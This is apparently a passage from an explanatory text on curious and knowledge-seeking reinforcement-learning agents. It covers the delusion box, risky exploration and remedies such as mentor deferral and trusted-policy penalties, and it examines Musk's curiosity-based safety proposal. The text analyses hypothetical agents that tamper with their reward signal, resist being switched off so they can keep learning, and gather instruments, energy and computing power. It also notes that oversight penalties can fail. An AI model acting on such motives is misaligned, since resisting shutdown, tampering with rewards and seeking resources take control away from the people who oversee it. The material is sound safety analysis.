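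Designers could also remove the dangers from the environment, which Cohen and colleagues compare to parents letting a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Or designers could promise the agent near-maximum reward forever, but an agent that believed this promise would have no reason to improve. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant says that attempts to weaken the guarantee tend to lead back to maximizing expected reward over a range of plausible worlds, which is roughly what AIXI does.

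### Agents that seek only knowledge

The theorem is about agents that explore in order to find reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined an idealized agent that needs no reward from outside and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. It starts with a list of all the computable worlds it might be in, each with a prior weight. Its utility after a history h is

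u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total weight of the worlds that are still consistent with h. If eight equally likely worlds make up the whole list and one observation rules out four, the utility rises from −1 to −0.5. The agent plans to have ruled out as much as possible by some distant time.

The original agent works only in deterministic worlds. If every world on the list predicts a definite result for each toss of a coin, then each toss rules out worlds holding about half of the remaining weight, and the agent can go on tossing forever. This is the noisy-TV problem in an agent with unlimited computing power, so weak models are not its only cause.

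Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by including random worlds and maximizing expected information gain. Once the agent is sure that a coin is fair, another toss gives it no information about which world it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the older type "entropy-seeking" and the newer type "information-seeking". *AIXIjs* (2017) compared them in a grid world with a tile of pure noise next to the start. The entropy-seeking agents watched the tile and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

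Orseau and colleagues also show that the newer agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This is compatible with the irreversibility argument because the agent still needs some reason to suspect a trap. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that room D is a pit, and it has yet to learn the 100 lights in room C. By opening D, the agent would gain 1 bit of information but lose the chance to learn 50 bits, on average, from room C. It will therefore study room C first.

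Once a far-sighted knowledge seeker has learned everything else, though, it goes into the pit because it has no other learning to give up. It therefore postpones irreversible risks instead of refusing them, and could do so indefinitely in a world with much left to learn. None of the practical agents in the earlier sections plans this far ahead or has such complete beliefs.

### Can an agent fake its own knowledge?

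An agent that pursues a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward signal than to do its task. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which the agent can program to change what its senses receive from the world.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show maximum reward at every step once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing, where r̄ is the average reward it could get without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. An agent rewarded for correct predictions sets the box to produce predictable observations, so it no longer observes the world.

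A knowledge-seeking agent gains no information from messages it programs the box to show, because they are consistent with every world that contains such a box and so don't help the agent tell those worlds apart. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box. They call this an argument, not a theorem, and make it for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

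Orseau made a broader claim in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. He said that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because an agent already knows whatever it would put there. That is plausible for an agent with unlimited computing power, but a real agent can write a short program whose output it can't predict, then learn something by running it. It can keep setting itself new puzzles this way for as long as it has electricity.

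Rewards for learning progress are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose room C had a button that rearranged its lights at random. An agent rewarded for learning progress earns 0.95 from its first 300 visits. If it then presses the button, about half of its predictions have the wrong sign, and the next 300 visits earn it about 1.5. It can keep pressing the button and relearning the lights forever without learning anything of lasting use. The same objection applies to rewarding Schmidhuber's compression progress, since each new arrangement gives the agent another repeated pattern to compress.

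A designer could penalize the agent for every rise in prediction error as well as rewarding it for every fall. The two rounds together would then earn 0.92, less than the first alone, so the agent would have no incentive to press the button. But it would also lose reward whenever the world changed through no action of its own, which would give it a reason to avoid places where that happens.

An agent that makes its own puzzles can satisfy its curiosity without exploring the outside world. This isn't necessarily a malfunction. Many mathematicians spend their careers on problems that other mathematicians invented, and some of the results turn out to be useful.

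### Survival and resources

A knowledge-seeking agent has to keep operating to learn. Ring and Orseau consider what happens when the environment can rewrite an agent's program. The reward-seeking agent can get unlimited reward from the delusion box, so all it has left to do is protect its own code. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, and the threat of death makes it more cautious. But it still has to observe new things, because it gains no knowledge by surviving without them.

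A planning agent rewarded for novelty would avoid being switched off because it would miss everything it could have learned afterwards. The more it still expected to learn, the harder it would resist. The curious agents in Atari games had a different motive. They avoided dying because it sent them back to familiar scenes.

The case for acquiring resources is similar. Suppose an agent with one telescope learns 1 bit a day and would have to stop observing for 30 days to build a second. It should build if it cares about what it will know after 100 days, because using two telescopes for the last 70 would yield 140 bits instead of 100. But after 40 days it would have only 20 bits instead of 40, so it shouldn't build if that is its horizon. An agent therefore has a motive to gather instruments, energy and computing power if it has a distant horizon and a large world to study, but not if it has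 only four rooms to learn.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a different danger in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent has an incentive to gain power to control its own reward. An ideal knowledge seeker lacks that incentive, because seizing the reward channel would teach it little. It could still compete with people for resources that help it learn, such as telescopes. All of this reasoning is about idealized agents, and the experiments with curious agents in games and simulated rooms gave them no real chance to acquire resources.

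### Would a maximally curious AI spare humanity?

Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety measure when he introduced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023. He argued that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023), and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity. NBC San Diego reports that he preferred this to explicitly programming morality into an AI, because that would require judgment calls.

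The proposal has a serious argument behind it. Human societies are among the most complex things known and keep producing new behaviour. An agent that destroyed a civilization could then study only what remained of it. The room D calculation supports this point, since a far-sighted knowledge seeker avoids closing off a large source of information for a small immediate gain. Such an agent would also have no use for rewards it could fake, which removes one reason to seize control from people.

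Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposed the plan within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), though he welcomed Musk's concern about the dangers. A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, calls the idea actively harmful and asks what "curiosity" means in it. Most people value truth because it helps them get other things they want, while a child who loves dinosaurs values it for its own sake. An AI that values truth as a means to other things still needs some other goal, and the proposal doesn't supply one.

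Whether an AI that values novelty for its own sake would find people interesting depends on how it measures novelty. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error would find a screen of white noise more interesting than any person. If it is rewarded for learning progress, people interest it only while it is getting better at predicting them. Expected information gain best suits Musk's argument that a curious AI would preserve humanity because people are interesting, since this measure doesn't reward noise and can make an agent that plans far ahead careful with things that can't be replaced.

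Rewarding novelty doesn't protect people's welfare. A biologist may find mice fascinating and still dissect them. Some of the most informative experiments on a society, such as cutting off its food, would be terrible for its members. An AI interested only in information would consider that harm only to the extent that it limited what the AI could learn later.

Information gain also doesn't determine how many people the AI should keep. Suppose the AI wants to know the average of some human trait, and its prior variance about that average equals the variance between individuals. By the formula given earlier, measuring 8 million people yields 7.9 nats and measuring 8 billion yields 11.4, so a thousand times as many people add only 3.5 nats. A defender of the proposal can reply that averages leave out what the AI could learn about each person's life. That is true, but the value of learning about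 those lives has to outweigh whatever else the AI could do with the same land and energy.

Musk compares humanity with lifeless planets, which would clearly teach a curious AI less. But an AI able to reshape the Earth could also build vast new instruments, create societies of artificial minds or invent its own puzzles, and some of these might well teach it more than people do. Curiosity would therefore give an AI a reason not to destroy humanity carelessly, but it would not ensure that people kept their freedom, their planet or their current numbers.

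Musk's later forecast was less specific. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind and wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't.

### Curiosity as a training aid

Musk's proposal makes curiosity a final goal. Nearly all the experiments with a task in earlier sections used curiosity temporarily, to help the agent find the task's reward. Never Give Up, for example, keeps a separate policy that ignores novelty.

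If developers train an agent in a simulator and then deploy it with its policy fixed, it no longer receives any novelty reward. The irreversibility argument then applies mainly to training, where a fall only ends an episode. But a policy that learned to play with dangerous objects, as some agents trained with random network distillation did, may keep doing so after the bonus is gone. Training in a simulator also protects the agent only from dangers that the simulator's designers included. An agent that keeps learning from a novelty reward after deployment explores in the real world, so the irreversibility argument applies in full.

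### Remedies and their costs

A novelty bonus that fades limits how long an agent explores, so task rewards eventually guide its behavior. Fading doesn't prevent a harmful first action, such as stepping into a pit, because the bonus is highest for actions the agent hasn't tried. And if the world changes after the agent stops exploring, it may never notice.

Constraints act earlier. Cohen, Catt and Hutter list older methods that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return, or that lead only to states similar to ones it has seen. Either rule would keep an agent out of room D if it had reason to doubt it could get back, but before the first visits it has the same doubt about room C. A person can set cruder limits that don't depend on the agent's beliefs, as Yin and colleagues did in 2026 for the joints of their robot arm, but someone has to foresee the danger.

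Another constraint keeps the agent close to a policy that people already trust. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe this as a common safeguard, and note that current language models trained by reinforcement learning use it. The agent pays a penalty that grows as its choices depart from the trusted policy's:

penalty = λ·log[π(a|s)/π_trusted(a|s)]

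averaged over its actions. If the agent always takes an action that the trusted policy takes once in a thousand times, it pays 6.9λ each time. The penalty is the same whether the unusual action is a disaster or a discovery, so the safeguard works directly against exploration. The paper also warns that it can fail.

#### Asking a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, perhaps a human. When it isn't exploring, it does whatever it expects to earn the most reward. At each step, it hands control to the mentor with probability

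β = Σ_m Σ_k [1/(m²(m+1))]·min{1, (η/m)·V_{m,k}}

Here V_{m,k} is the information the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain by watching the mentor for m steps. The first sum runs over all lengths m and the second over k from 0 to m − 1. The weights add up to 1, so β is an average over many possible observation lengths. With η = 0.1, an agent that expects 2 bits per step at every length defers to the mentor 20% of the time.

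The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep gaining information at a steady rate forever, and β falls to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove this, and also that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's. The agent can also outperform the mentor, unlike an agent that only imitates.

One experiment placed Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, in a 10-by-10 grid where squares could contain reward dispensers or traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while an agent that entered a trap received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.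 The other agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the test shows the value of that knowledge more than the value of Mentee's rule for asking.

Mentoring takes a person's time, and the mentor has to be safe for the task. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if its model is wrong. A supervisor who only blocks dangerous actions would interfere less. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer this approach when the supervisor can recognize the danger, but point out that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them.

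#### Turning the bonus into a penalty

Disagreement between models can discourage novelty if the agent subtracts it from the reward:

r = r_ext − λ·(disagreement)

*MOPO* (2020), short for "model-based offline policy optimization", uses such a penalty. It trains a policy inside a world model learned from recorded data, and reduces the imagined reward wherever an ensemble indicates that the model may be wrong. This keeps the policy where the recorded data make the model reliable. The penalties based on random network distillation, described earlier, serve the same purpose.

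How well a disagreement penalty protects an agent depends heavily on the record used to train its models. If five untrained models disagree equally about every room in the four-room example, a penalty makes rooms C and D equally unattractive, just as a bonus made them equally attractive, because disagreement measures how uncertain the predictions are, not how harmful a visit would be. If the models have first trained on visits by someone who used rooms A, B and C but avoided D, the penalty keeps the agent out of the pit in D. It would deter the agent just as strongly if D held a treasure that the earlier visitor had missed.

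The penalty for entering room D can also be too small, because if all five models wrongly predict that the agent can return, they disagree little.
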